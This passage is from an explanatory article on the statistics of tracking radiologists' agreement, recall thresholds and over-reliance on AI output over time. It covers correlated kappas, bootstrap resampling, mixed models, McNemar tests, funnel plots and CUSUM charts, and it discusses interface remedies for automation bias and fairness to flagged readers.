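At 30 seconds each, that is seven hours of work. Spread over two years, it seems bearable, though not for every reader and every type of examination. Research volunteers will do much more. According to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*, the five radiologists in the Munich study each read 1,861 chest X-rays five times.

### Why the two kappas are not independent

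When the same cases appear in both periods, the chance errors in the two kappas are related. A sample that happens to contain many clear-cut cases will raise both. The test for a difference has to include this relationship:

z = (kappa₁ − kappa₂) ÷ √(variance₁ + variance₂ − 2 × covariance)

Leaving out the covariance usually makes the standard error too large, so real changes go unnoticed. In Vanbelle's blood clot data, kappa with the standard test was 0.41 (standard error 0.12) for one new method and 0.71 (standard error 0.10) for another. If the two kappas were independent, z would be 1.92 and the p value 0.055. But they had a correlation of 0.43 because both came from the same 50 patients, and the correct p value was 0.013.

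Cao, Sen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing agreement with multiple raters on correlated kappa statistics*, measured this loss of power in simulations. With 30 raters, 40 cases and true kappas of 0.85 and 0.81, a test that accounted for the dependence detected the difference 40% of the time, compared with 20% for a test that ignored it.

They then applied their method to 72 gastroenterologists who had judged 35 images of the gullet in ordinary white light, and at least 14 days later judged the same images with an extra narrow-band view. Kappa for rings fell from 0.55 to 0.49 (p = 0.002). Cao and colleagues conclude that the extra view does not help. But it always came second, so the fall could also be due to the passage of time or less careful work on a repeated survey. A department that introduces AI between two measurements of agreement will have the same problem.

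Dependence between images from the same patient has the opposite effect. If a study includes both breasts of each woman, the two tend to resemble each other, and treating them as separate cases makes the standard error too small. The usual approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of images per patient and r is how strongly they resemble each other. With two breasts and an r of 0.5, the variance is 1.5 times as large, so 120 breasts provide about as much information as 80 unrelated ones.

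### A bootstrap that keeps each case together

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary by drawing new samples from the data itself. Vanbelle and Albert, in *A bootstrap method for comparing correlated kappa coefficients*, recommend it as a simple way to compare kappas from the same cases. For two periods, it works like this:

1. List the cases, with all the readings of each case from both periods in one row.
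2. Draw a new sample of the same size at random from these rows, putting each row back after drawing it. Some cases will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate kappa for each period from the new sample, and subtract the first from the second.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The standard deviation of the differences is the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form a confidence interval.

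Keeping each row whole preserves the relationship between the two kappas, so nobody has to calculate the covariance.

Suppose two readers judge the same 60 cases in spring and again in autumn. Each reader calls 30 of them abnormal in both seasons.

| Spring | Autumn | Cases |
|---|---|---:|
| Readers agree | Readers agree | 40 |
| Readers agree | Readers disagree | 10 |
| Readers disagree | Readers agree | 2 |
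| Readers disagree | Readers disagree | 8 |

The readers agree on 50 of the 60 cases in spring and 42 in autumn. Chance agreement is 50% in both seasons, so kappa falls from 0.67 to 0.40, a difference of −0.27. One new sample might contain 38 cases with agreement in both seasons, 13 with agreement only in spring, 1 with agreement only in autumn and 8 with agreement in neither. The kappas would then be about 0.70 and 0.30, a difference of −0.40. Over thousands of samples, the differences have a standard deviation of about 0.11, and 95% of them lie between roughly −0.5 and −0.06. The p value for the change is about 0.02. Treating the kappas as independent would give a standard error of 0.15 and a p value of about 0.08.

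The procedure resamples the cases but not the readers, so it treats these two readers as fixed. With more than two readers, one can calculate Fleiss' kappa in each period and resample the cases in the same way. A claim about readers in general would also require resampling the readers, which works badly when there are only a few.

The bootstrap test also finds a difference slightly too often when there is none. Vanbelle and Albert simulated studies of 50 to 100 cases in which three kappas were truly equal. The test declared a difference 6% to 9% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A p value just below 0.05 from a study of this size is therefore weak evidence of a difference.

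### When a more complex method is worthwhile

If each patient contributes several images, the simplest solution is a bootstrap that resamples whole patients. Vanbelle (2017), in *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data*, compares this with a direct formula for the variances and covariances. The two gave similar results in her simulations, but the formula drops cases with missing readings. In a study of swallowing examinations, it could use only 14 of the 20 patients for one measure, whereas the bootstrap used all 20. The formula was faster, but the bootstrap took only 16 seconds. With any method, a very small study may fail to detect even large differences in agreement. Kappas of 0.54, 0.75 and 0.90 from those 20 patients did not differ significantly.

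Barnhart and Williamson (2002), in *Weighted Least-Squares Approach for Comparing Correlated Kappa*, offer another formula. It starts from a table that classifies every case by all four readings, two from each period, and derives both kappas and their covariance from the proportions in the cells. With yes/no answers the table has 16 cells, but with five BI-RADS categories it has 625, most empty. Vanbelle explains that the method usually needs most of the important counts in each period's own table to be above five. The method can include factors with a few categories, such as the type of machine, but not continuous ones such as age. It is useful for a programme with hundreds of yes/no readings and a few groups to compare, but otherwise the bootstrap makes the same comparison with fewer conditions.

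Generalised estimating equations can adjust for many differences between patients at once, which an analysis of routine cases requires and neither of the previous methods can do. The analyst fits two linked sets of equations, one for how often each reader uses each category and the other for how kappa depends on factors such as time, age and machine. If the first set omits something that affects how often readers call cases abnormal, the estimate of kappa may be biased. The standard errors may also be unreliable with 30 cases or fewer. In the simulations that tested the bootstrap, this method stayed closest to the intended 5%, but it takes much more programming.

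For fresh samples in which each case has a single pair of readings, Lipsitz and colleagues proposed a simpler method, which Vanbelle also describes. The analyst predicts each reader's probability of calling a case abnormal, uses those probabilities to calculate the agreement expected by chance, and tests whether agreement beyond that level changes with time.

When many readers use ordered categories, the mixed models of the statisticians Kerrie Nelson and Don Edwards are a good choice. They treat each case as having an underlying severity, and each reader as having a tendency to choose higher or lower categories. The main result is a correlation:

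ρ = case variance ÷ (case variance + reader variance + 1)

The 1 is the residual variance on the model's scale. A further formula converts ρ into a coefficient similar to kappa. *How do clinicians rate patient’s performance status using the ECOG performance scale?*, a study of how cancer clinicians grade patients' fitness, describes this kind of coefficient as unaffected by prevalence. That is true only to the extent that the model correctly assumes how severity is distributed, which it may not in screening, where nearly all cases are normal.

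*Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ* applies these models to nine pathologists who graded the same slides of an early breast cancer, and adjusts for their experience, country and grading guidelines. *Inter and intra-observer agreement of arterial wall contrast-enhanced ultrasonography* applies a version for groups that score the same patients twice. The models are worth using with perhaps ten or more readers, particularly if some readings are missing. With two or three readers, the estimate of how much readers vary would be nearly useless.

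### Separating general drift from dependence on AI

A mixed model can also answer a question that a comparison of kappas can't, which is whether readers have changed in general or only in how they respond to AI. The readings must include some with AI and some without it in every period. For cases on which the AI output is wrong, the model could be:

Log odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ × time + b₂ × AI + b₃ × time × AI + b₄ × new version + reader + case

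Time is in years from the start. AI is 1 when the reader can see the output and 0 otherwise. The reader and case terms are random effects, which allow for some readers being more accurate and some cases being easier. Suppose readers get these percentages right:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI off | 70% | 66% |
| AI on | 55% | 40% |

If we ignore the random effects and the version term, b₁ is −0.18, b₂ is −0.65 and b₃ is −0.42. The coefficient b₁ measures general drift, the yearly change when the AI is off, and shows that readers have become slightly worse at these cases even without AI. The coefficient b₂ shows that wrong output already did harm in the first year. The interaction, b₃, is the extra yearly change when the output is visible, and a negative value means that readers increasingly follow the AI when it is wrong.

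"Dependence" can also mean a loss of unaided skill, which would produce a different pattern. If accuracy without AI fell from 70% to 60% while accuracy with AI stayed at 55%, b₁ would be negative and b₃ positive. Readers would need the AI more in general, but wrong output would not mislead them more often than before. b₁ and b₃ therefore need to be interpreted together.

Fitting the same model to cases where the AI is right is a useful check. If readers are following the AI more, their aided accuracy should rise on those cases and fall on cases where the AI is wrong. If it falls on both, they may be rushing instead. The model should also allow b₁ and b₃ to differ between readers, so that a large change in one or two readers isn't mistaken for a change in all of them.

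The version term is 1 only when the reader sees output from a new version of the software. The term is hard to estimate when the hospital switches every case to the new version on one day, because anything else that changed around that date will look like an effect of the update. A department can avoid this by storing both versions' output for its repeat cases and, for some months, showing each version on a random half of them. The difference between the halves estimates the effect of the version. The term is necessary even if both versions are wrong on the same cases, because readers might behave differently with a new version that puts more marks on the image.

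The main difficulty is collecting enough data. If the readings were independent, a study would need about 770 in each of the table's four cells, all on cases that the AI got wrong, to have an 80% chance of detecting the interaction. Using the same cases in all four cells reduces this number, but few departments could collect enough readings alone.

A non-significant interaction from a small study is therefore weak evidence of no difference. *Diagnostic Utility of Serial Radiography in Foot Osteomyelitis in People With Diabetes* fitted a similar model to data from four readers of foot X-rays. It found no evidence that seeing a later X-ray affected radiologists differently from other clinicians (p = 0.25). But even the overall effect of the later X-ray was very uncertain, with an odds ratio between 0.81 and 2.41, so the study could easily have missed a difference between the groups.

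### AI-drafted reports over seven batches

*Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, the best-known study of how radiologists change as they use AI, followed five radiologists through 756 chest X-rays in seven successive batches. For each X-ray, a research model drafted a description of the findings, which the radiologist could accept or edit. The study included no readings without AI. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds over the experiment, and the share of drafts that radiologists accepted without changes rose from 54.6% to 60.2%.

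A change in the mix of cases is unlikely to explain the whole increase in acceptance. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) reports that radiologists accepted 68.9% of drafts for normal X-rays and 52.6% for abnormal ones. If acceptance depended only on whether an X-ray was normal, the share of normal X-rays would have had to rise from about 12% to 47% to produce the increase.

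It is less clear that the radiologists came to rely more on the AI. In the model above, their trend combines b₁ and b₃, which only readings without AI could separate. People get faster at most repetitive tasks. Reading time fell by 9% to 23% within a single session in the studies that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reanalysed, none of which tested AI. Greater acceptance is harder to attribute to practice alone, but the radiologists may have learned which differences in wording were not worth editing.

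The most useful figure would be the share of wrong drafts that radiologists accepted at the start and end of the study. Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues say the growing acceptance did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports. They call for studies in clinical practice to test whether long exposure changes what radiologists are willing to accept.

### A shifted threshold

A reader's recall threshold can change without any loss of consistency. Suppose a reader judges 200 repeat cases twice last year and twice this year, recalling 40 in each reading last year and 60 in each reading this year. In both years, the reader gives the same answer both times on 95% of the cases. Kappa rises from 0.84 to 0.88, so by that measure the reader has become slightly more consistent, even though the reader now recalls 50% more women.

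Kappa can miss such a shift even when it compares one year with the other. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* explains that studies of a single reader often assume the order of the two readings makes no difference. To detect a shift, one has to look at the direction of the changes. McNemar's test does this for yes/no answers:

Chi-square = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b is the number of cases that changed from normal to abnormal, and c is the number that changed from abnormal to normal. Random inconsistency should make b and c about equal. If 24 of the 200 cases changed to abnormal and four changed to normal, chi-square is 400/28, or 14.3, which is above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. If 14 had changed each way, chi-square would be zero, although the reader would have been equally inconsistent.

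The Stuart-Maxwell test extends this to several categories by asking whether the reader used each one equally often on both occasions. Real readings show why it is worth running these tests as well as calculating kappa. In *Evaluation of mammographic density patterns*, a radiologist classified 375 mammograms twice, using several scales of breast density and tissue pattern. *The agreement chart* reprints the full tables. Grouping the categories on two of the scales into lower and higher risk gives:

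| | BI-RADS density | Tabár pattern |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lower risk both times | 275 | 195 |
| Lower, then higher | 10 | 24 |
| Higher, then lower | 14 | 12 |
| Higher risk both times | 76 | 144 |
| Kappa | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| McNemar p value | 0.41 | 0.046 |

The kappas are almost the same, but on the Tabár scale twice as many mammograms moved up as down. The Stuart-Maxwell test on all four Tabár categories gives p = 0.03, compared with 0.64 for BI-RADS. This is only weak evidence of a shift, since an exact McNemar's test gives p = 0.065 and the radiologist used several scales. It would still be a good reason to check whether the next set of readings shifts in the same direction.

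Both tests are for one reader. For a group, a mixed model with the recall decision as its outcome is better, because pooling many readers' answers to the same cases would treat those answers as independent. Patel used such a model for 227 radiologists in *Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Follow-up Recommendations in Chest Radiography* and found that AI raised the odds of recommending treatment or follow-up. The radiologists may have lowered their threshold for these recommendations, or the AI may have revealed findings that needed follow-up. Telling these apart requires measuring sensitivity and specificity against a reference standard.

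### Changes within one session

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues made this distinction when analysing single reading sessions. They modelled the probability of a correct answer, with an interaction between a case's position in the session and whether it was truly abnormal. Readers who gradually raise their threshold for calling a case abnormal will get more normal cases right and more abnormal cases wrong, so the interaction will be significant. It was significant in the three longest sessions, but the pattern differed. Over 60 bone X-rays, specificity rose by 27 percentage points and sensitivity hardly changed. Over 100 CT scans, sensitivity fell by 41 points, as mentioned earlier, while specificity rose by only 3.

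A higher threshold doesn't seem to explain the CT result by itself. Readers gave the top confidence score to 61% of the scans with a nodule in the first 25 cases and to 32% in the last 25. The share with the lowest score rose from 10% to 41%. If readers had only become more cautious, more scores should have fallen in between. Many readers probably no longer saw the nodules, perhaps because they were searching less thoroughly at the experiment's fixed scrolling speed.

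In the shortest sessions, which had 27 mammograms, sensitivity rose by 15 points and specificity by 8 points as readers went on, which looks like warming up. The researchers did not design any of these studies to measure change within a session, and they did not correct for the number of tests they ran, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain.

Even so, changes of this size within an hour or two could easily be mistaken for a change between years. If a department's repeat cases came early in the session one year and late the next, agreement might fall for that reason alone. The department should place repeat cases at random points in the session, use sessions of the same length each year, and record each case's position so that it can be included in the model.

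## Setting alarm limits and finding the cause

Comparing two years of results can't reveal a problem until the second year is over. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, describe the same delay in German hospitals, where up to a year and a half could pass between a poor result and any response. Control charts shorten the delay by adding each result as it arrives and raising an alarm when the record departs too far from what chance would produce.

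### Comparing readers with a funnel plot

A funnel plot shows one point for each reader, with the number of cases on the horizontal axis and a result, such as the recall rate, on the vertical axis. A horizontal line marks the target, and curved limits on either side show how far chance could move a reader away from it:

Limits = p ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the target, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% limits or 3.09 for 99.8% limits. The limits narrow as n grows, which gives the plot its shape. For a target recall rate of 4%:

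| Examinations read | 95% limits | 99.8% limits |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 2.8% to 5.2% | 2.1% to 5.9% |
| 5,000 | 3.5% to 4.5% | 3.1% to 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 3.6% to 4.4% | 3.4% to 4.6% |

Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, call a poor result beyond the 95% limit an alert, which is a reason to talk to the person concerned. A poor result beyond the 99.8% limit is an alarm, which might start a review. A recall rate of 5% is unremarkable after 1,000 examinations but outside both limits after 5,000.

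The formula works badly for small counts. If a reader with a true miss rate of 20% sees eight known cancers, the upper 95% limit is 48%, so four or more misses put the reader outside it. This happens by chance 5.6% of the time, not the intended 2.5%. Seaton and Manktelow (2012), in *The probability of being identified as an outlier*, found that such discrepancies were common with hospital death rates. Exact binomial probabilities give better limits when there are few cases.

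Readers can also differ for harmless reasons. Geertse, Tetteroo and colleagues (2025), in *Applying the “positive predictive value–recall diagram” to monitor performance*, report that the median recall rate in the Dutch screening programme in 2019 was 5.9% at a woman's first screening and 1.8% at later ones. A reader who happened to get more first screenings would look too cautious unless the analysis allowed for this.

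Even after such adjustments, results usually vary more than expected by chance, which statisticians call overdispersion. Pavlou and colleagues found this in heart surgery deaths at 41 hospitals, where the variance was 4.4 times what was expected. Correcting for it made the limits about twice as wide and left only two hospitals outside them. The correction avoids many false alarms, but it treats the existing spread as acceptable. If half of a department's readers had started to over-rely on AI, the limits could widen enough to include them all.

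### A running total of misses

A funnel plot usually summarises a whole year. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, changes after every case, so it suits a single reader or department. Suppose a department accepts a miss rate of 20% on known cancers and wants to detect a rise to 40%:

1. Start the total at zero.
2. For each cancer missed, add ln(0.40 ÷ 0.20), or 0.69.
3. For each cancer found, add ln(0.60 ÷ 0.80), which is −0.29.
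4. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
5. If it reaches 3, raise the alarm, investigate, and start again from zero.

Each score measures how much better a miss rate of 40% explains the result than a rate of 20%. A total of 3 means that the results since the total last left zero are about 20 times as likely at the higher rate. Here is an invented run of 14 cancers, with F for found and M for missed:

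| Cancer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | F | F | M | F | F | F | M | M | F | M | M | F | M | M |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.38 | 1.09 | 1.78 | 2.47 | 2.18 | 2.87 | 3.56 |

The miss on cancer 3 has no lasting effect, because the next three finds bring the total back to zero. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of good results can't build up credit that would hide a later decline, as *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, explains.

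Once the miss rate is 40%, the total rises by an average of 0.40 × 0.693 − 0.60 × 0.288, or about 0.105 per cancer. Starting from zero, the total takes about 23 known cancers on average to reach 3, but the delay varies widely. Dividing 3 by 0.105 gives a higher estimate of about 30 cancers, or over a year at one a fortnight, because it ignores the floor, which cancels some of the downward steps.

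A department that inserts 40 known cancers a year among 14 readers would detect a shared decline in well under a year. Detecting a decline in one reader, who sees about three of those cancers a year, would take eight to ten years. The department's chart can't show that decline sooner, because doubling one reader's miss rate raises the overall rate only from 20% to about 21%.

The department needs a separate chart for cancers that the AI missed, with its own baseline, since those are the cases that reveal over-reliance. It also needs a chart for false recalls, because otherwise a reader could keep the miss chart at zero by recalling everyone.

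CUSUM totals have no direct clinical meaning. For plentiful results such as recall rates, a moving average is easier to read because it stays in percentages:

New average = λ × latest result + (1 − λ) × previous average

Suppose a department reads 400 examinations a week, recalls 4% of women, and sets λ to 0.1. Limits set three standard errors from 4% are about 3.3% and 4.7%. If the true rate rises to 5%, the average crosses the upper limit after about 11 weeks. *Risk-adjusted monitoring of surgical performance* lists both methods and notes that the CUSUM is good at detecting small, lasting changes.

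### False alarms

A CUSUM chart will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing has changed. With an alarm limit of 3 and a steady miss rate of 20%, a false alarm occurs about once every 270 known cancers. A reader who sees one known cancer a fortnight will therefore get a false alarm about once in ten years. But if 14 such readers each have a chart, the department will get one about every nine months.

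Raising the limit to 4 would cut the rate of false alarms by a half to two-thirds, but detecting a real change would take about ten more cancers. Published limits may have been set for a different kind of test. *Severe head injury in children*, a study of intensive care units, used limits of 2.9 and 4.6, with reported error rates of 5% and 1%. Those rates apply to a test that stops when it reaches a decision, not to a chart that resets to zero and runs for years.

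Hubig and colleagues suggest choosing the chance of a false alarm over a fixed period and finding the limit by simulation. The department simulates many series of, say, 40 cancers at the acceptable miss rate, records the highest total in each, and sets the limit so that only 5% of those totals exceed it. In Hubig and colleagues' simulations, one indicator had a baseline of 19%, close to the miss rate used here. With 105 patients a year, the chart detected a tripling of the odds in 99% of simulated years. Hospitals with seven patients a year usually got no alarm, and most readers would have similarly few cases.

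Comparing many readers at once also produces false alarms. Of 40 readers with no real differences between them, two will on average fall outside the 95% limits. Pavlou and colleagues recommend controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged readers who are not true outliers. This misses fewer true outliers than a correction designed to prevent even one false alarm.

Partial pooling makes the individual estimates themselves less extreme. It combines each reader's result with the group average:

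Pooled estimate = w × reader's rate + (1 − w) × group rate

The weight w is the variance of true differences between readers, divided by that variance plus the variance due to chance. Suppose the group misses 20% of known cancers and true miss rates have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. A reader who missed eight of 20 cancers has a raw rate of 40%, but w is only 0.31, so the pooled estimate is 26%. If the same reader had missed 40 of 100, w would be 0.69 and the estimate 34%. The pooled estimate is usually a better guess than the raw rate, but it makes a truly poor reader with few cases look nearly average. A department should also show the uncertainty around the estimate.

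### Allowing for difficult cases

A reader who happens to get several faint cancers can trigger an alarm through bad luck. The risk-adjusted CUSUM avoids this by changing the scores according to p, the chance that an acceptable reader would miss that particular cancer:

Score for a miss = ln[R ÷ (1 − p + R × p)]

Score for a find = ln[1 ÷ (1 − p + R × p)]

R is the factor increase in the odds of a miss that the department wants to detect. A rise in the miss rate from 20% to 40% corresponds to an R of 2.67.

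| Expected miss rate for the case | If missed | If found |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | +0.90 | −0.08 |
| 20% | +0.69 | −0.29 |
| 60% | +0.29 | −0.69 |

Missing an obvious cancer now counts three times as much as missing a very difficult one, and finding the difficult one earns much more credit.

Colleagues' readings of the same cases are the natural source for the expected rates, but a chart of over-reliance must use readings made without AI. If the AI missed a fairly visible cancer and most aided readers then overlooked it, their results would make the case look difficult, and the chart would count misses caused by over-reliance as expected. The department should also fix the expected rates before monitoring begins, so that a decline shared by all readers doesn't lower the standard.

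### Tracing a signal

An alarm shows that results have changed, but not why. It makes sense to first check explanations that don't involve the reader, because they are usually quicker to check and a mistaken accusation is hard to withdraw.

1. **Cases and reference standard.** Compare the share of cancers, the types of finding and the number of first screenings with the baseline period. Then find out whether follow-up has become longer or different experts are setting the correct answers. If so, rescore some old cases by the new standard.
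2. **The AI.** Look for a new software version, a changed threshold, or a new scanner that produces different images. Run the current version on stored cases with known answers. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework for radiology departments, treats such surveillance as a permanent phase of using AI.
3. **Workload.** Compare the length of lists, the time of day, interruptions and staffing.
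4. **The reader.** Compare unaided and aided results, and ask the reader what has changed. The answer may be a new monitor or an illness.

If the department has three sets of results, their pattern can help narrow down the cause of an alarm. The table lists the changes expected from each cause. No study has tested these patterns on real alarms.

| Cause | Unaided | Aided, AI right | Aided, AI wrong |
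|---|---|---|---|
| Harder cases | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| AI makes more errors | Same | About the same | About the same, but with more such cases |
| Heavier workload | Worse | Slightly worse | Worse |
| Reader follows the AI more | Same | Same or better | Worse |
| Reader follows the AI less | Same | Worse | Better |
| Reader has lost unaided skill | Worse | Nearly the same | Worse |

The second row is the easiest to misread. Suppose a reader finds 90% of the cancers that the AI marks and 50% of those it misses. If the AI misses 10% of cancers, the reader finds 86% overall. If an update makes the AI miss 20%, the reader finds 82% without any change in behaviour. On a chart of overall sensitivity, the drop caused by the update would look like a decline in the reader's own performance.

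Harder cases, a heavier workload and lost skill all make unaided results worse. As with changes in agreement, repeat cases can show whether the new cases are harder. The effect of a heavier workload should be largest on busy days and appear in several readers, whereas lost skill should still be evident in a quiet session. A change in the reference standard produces no distinctive pattern, because it can move cases from the "AI right" column to "AI wrong" or back.

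The department should also look at false alarms before deciding that a reader has become worse. If a reader misses more cancers but recalls fewer healthy women in all three columns, the operating point has probably shifted. Causes can also occur together. For example, a new version of the AI may make different errors and change how much readers trust it.

### Testing remedies

A department that finds its readers following wrong AI output can use the same measurements to test whether a remedy works. The test must include cases where the AI is right as well as cases where it is wrong, because a remedy that made readers ignore the AI would look excellent if only the AI-wrong cases were counted. Detecting a fall from 36% to 24% in the rate of following wrong advice takes about 225 readings of AI-wrong cases with the remedy and 225 without it, even if all the readings are independent.

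#### Marks shown on request

*Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, Gommers's doctoral thesis at Radboud University (2026), reports an experiment on the timing of AI output. Nine Dutch radiologists read 150 mammograms, half with cancer, in three sessions at least 18 days apart. In one session they had no AI. In another, they saw the AI's overall rating (low, intermediate or elevated) at once but had to click a button to see its marks. In the third, the rating and marks both appeared at once. Each radiologist did the sessions in a random order, and Gommers deliberately included many cases that the AI had got wrong.

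| | No AI | Marks on request | Everything at once |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AUC, all 150 cases | 0.800 | 0.830 | 0.829 |
| AUC, AI right (102 cases) | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.970 |
| AUC, AI wrong (48 cases) | 0.383 | 0.230 | 0.213 |
| Sensitivity, cancers the AI missed | 27.2% | 19.8% | 12.3% |

The AUCs in the third row are below 0.5 because that group combines cancers the software rated as low suspicion with normal cases it rated as suspicious. Even without AI, radiologists tended to rank the normal cases as more suspicious than the cancers, and both forms of AI output made this significantly worse. Gommers concludes that radiologists are prone to automation bias whenever the marks appear.

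The experiment is good evidence that showing the marks only on request doesn't remove the problem, but much weaker evidence on whether hiding AI output can help readers find the cancers the AI missed. Judging by the percentages, there were only nine of these, which the radiologists found in 22 of 81 readings without AI, 16 with marks on request and 10 with everything visible. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant (p = 0.058). The software also rated all nine cancers "low" and placed no marks on them, so both displays gave the radiologists practically the same information. The obvious next step, as Gommers notes, is to hide the overall rating too.

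Seven of the nine radiologists preferred to see marks on request, and three of those would have hidden the rating as well. Average reading time was 35 seconds with either kind of AI display and 32 without AI, not a significant difference. The preference may be a reason to offer that option, but it isn't evidence that the option makes readings more accurate.

AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes a laboratory test of a stricter kind of hiding. Trafton Drew and colleagues at the University of Utah had students search mammogram-like images for a letter T among similar shapes. With ordinary marks, 30 students were much less likely to find a T that the software had missed, especially when only 10% of the images contained one. Another 31 students saw the software's assessment of a spot only after selecting it. They did slightly better with the software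 than without it when Ts were rare, and its misses did not affect them.

This makes sense, because people who have to search the image themselves can't be reassured by an absence of marks. But then the software can't point out what they overlooked, which is much of its value in screening. The participants were students looking for letters, and the two experiments used different people. Radiologists would have to repeat the comparison on mammograms before a hospital could rely on the result.

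#### Reading before seeing the AI

In the Milan experiment, radiologists followed wrong advice almost as often when they made their own decision before seeing it as when they did not. Heatmaps roughly halved the rate there, but they always came last.

However, reading first may have a legal advantage. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a 50-year-old patient who had sudden neurological symptoms and bleeding on a brain CT. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered permanent brain damage.

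Half the participants learned that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 106 of these 142 (nearly 75%) thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. The others learned that the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the result, and 74 of these 140 (53%) thought the same. The radiologist made the same mistake and harmed the patient equally in both versions. The difference in responses is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002).

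The experiment measured blame, so it provides no evidence that reading twice prevents errors. Unlike a real jury, the participants did not hear witnesses or discuss the case. AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would also reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality, which is the more worrying case for over-reliance. Michael Bernstein, the psychologist who led the study, acknowledges in the same article that a second reading takes time, and leaves each practice to weigh this against the legal risk.

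#### Stated uncertainty

Software could also flag cases where readers should not rely on it. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that Manisha Bahl, a radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, and her colleagues presented at the RSNA conference in December 2026. The system sorts mammograms into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain group for which it advises radiologists to use their own judgement.

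| | Unaided | Standard AI | AI with stated uncertainty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Negative predictive value | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

Hall's summary gives the last sensitivity as 93%, while the article gives 95%. Either would be a large improvement, but specificity, positive predictive value and AUC did not differ significantly. Sensitivity rose by more than 20 points without a clear gain in AUC, which could mean that readers had mainly become more willing to call cases abnormal, or that the study was too small to measure the AUC well. Bahl calls for larger reader studies.

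Negative predictive value is the share of negative readings that are correct. In ordinary screening it is above 99%, because cancer is rare. The unaided figure of 66% means that cancers were far more common in the test set, so the improvement to 95% won't carry over to a clinic. The published figures also don't show what happens when the software is wrong but reports high confidence. Readers might trust a "reliable negative" more than an ordinary one, and miss more of the cancers in that group. A test of this approach should therefore report over-reliance separately for each of the three groups.

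#### Feedback and practice without AI

The Dutch screening programme has long given feedback to groups. Every three years, auditors compare each reading unit's recall rate, cancer detection rate and positive predictive value with national targets. Geertse and colleagues followed 12 units over ten years and could check the outcomes of 24 recommendations, all about recall rates. The recall rate moved in the desired direction after 17 of them, and in 11 of those 17 cases it met the target within a year.

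Some of this improvement may be regression to the mean, since units received advice because their rates were unusual. The researchers suggest that feedback would work better if it were more frequent, included individual results and came with a specific plan. A department could apply this to over-reliance by showing readers the cancers that they and the AI both missed, then testing those readers on different cancers.

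Regular practice without AI is a reasonable precaution against loss of skill, but studies of colonoscopy disagree about whether that loss occurs. None of the reader studies described here tested whether such practice prevents it. A programme could test this by randomly assigning half its readers to one AI-free session a week and comparing both halves on the same unaided test a year later.

### Fairness to readers

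Individual scores should go first to the reader concerned and to one person responsible for quality. Managers can see the department's totals. Restricting individual scores in this way limits the harm from false alarms, which could easily outnumber real ones. The example with 14 readers would produce about four false alarms every three years. If one reader deteriorated every two years, only about a quarter of all alarms would be real.

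Testing flagged readers again before acting would remove most false alarms. The department could give each flagged reader 30 new cancers of ordinary difficulty and confirm the alarm only if the reader misses ten or more. A reader with a true miss rate of 40% has an 82% chance of missing that many, compared with 6% for a reader at 20%. About five in six confirmed alarms would be real. The department must not count the cases that triggered the alarm, because bad luck may have caused some of those misses. Until the result is in, a colleague can also read the flagged reader's cases, which protects patients without assuming that the reader is at fault.

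Readers should know the alarm rule in advance and be able to challenge individual cases, since the reference standard may be wrong. In England, as described earlier, a poor test result leads to an offer of support and training. This seems better than a penalty, particularly while the measurements are so imprecise.

The choice of score matters as much as who sees it. If the department ranks readers by how often they override the AI, those with high rates can improve their rank by accepting output they doubt, and those with low rates can do so by rejecting a few harmless marks. Accepting doubtful output is over-reliance, and rejecting harmless marks makes the log useless for studying over-reliance. The mock-jury result suggests that fear of a lawsuit could also push readers to agree with the AI, because contradicting a correct flag attracts blame. Even a two-step record can be distorted, since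 a reader who expects someone to count changed answers may give a vague first answer or refuse to correct a wrong one.

A department can weaken these incentives by judging readers only on their final decisions in cases with known answers, and by giving equal attention to wrong output they accepted and correct output they rejected. It can still log overrides to find out where the software fails, as long as it doesn't use the log in anyone's appraisal.
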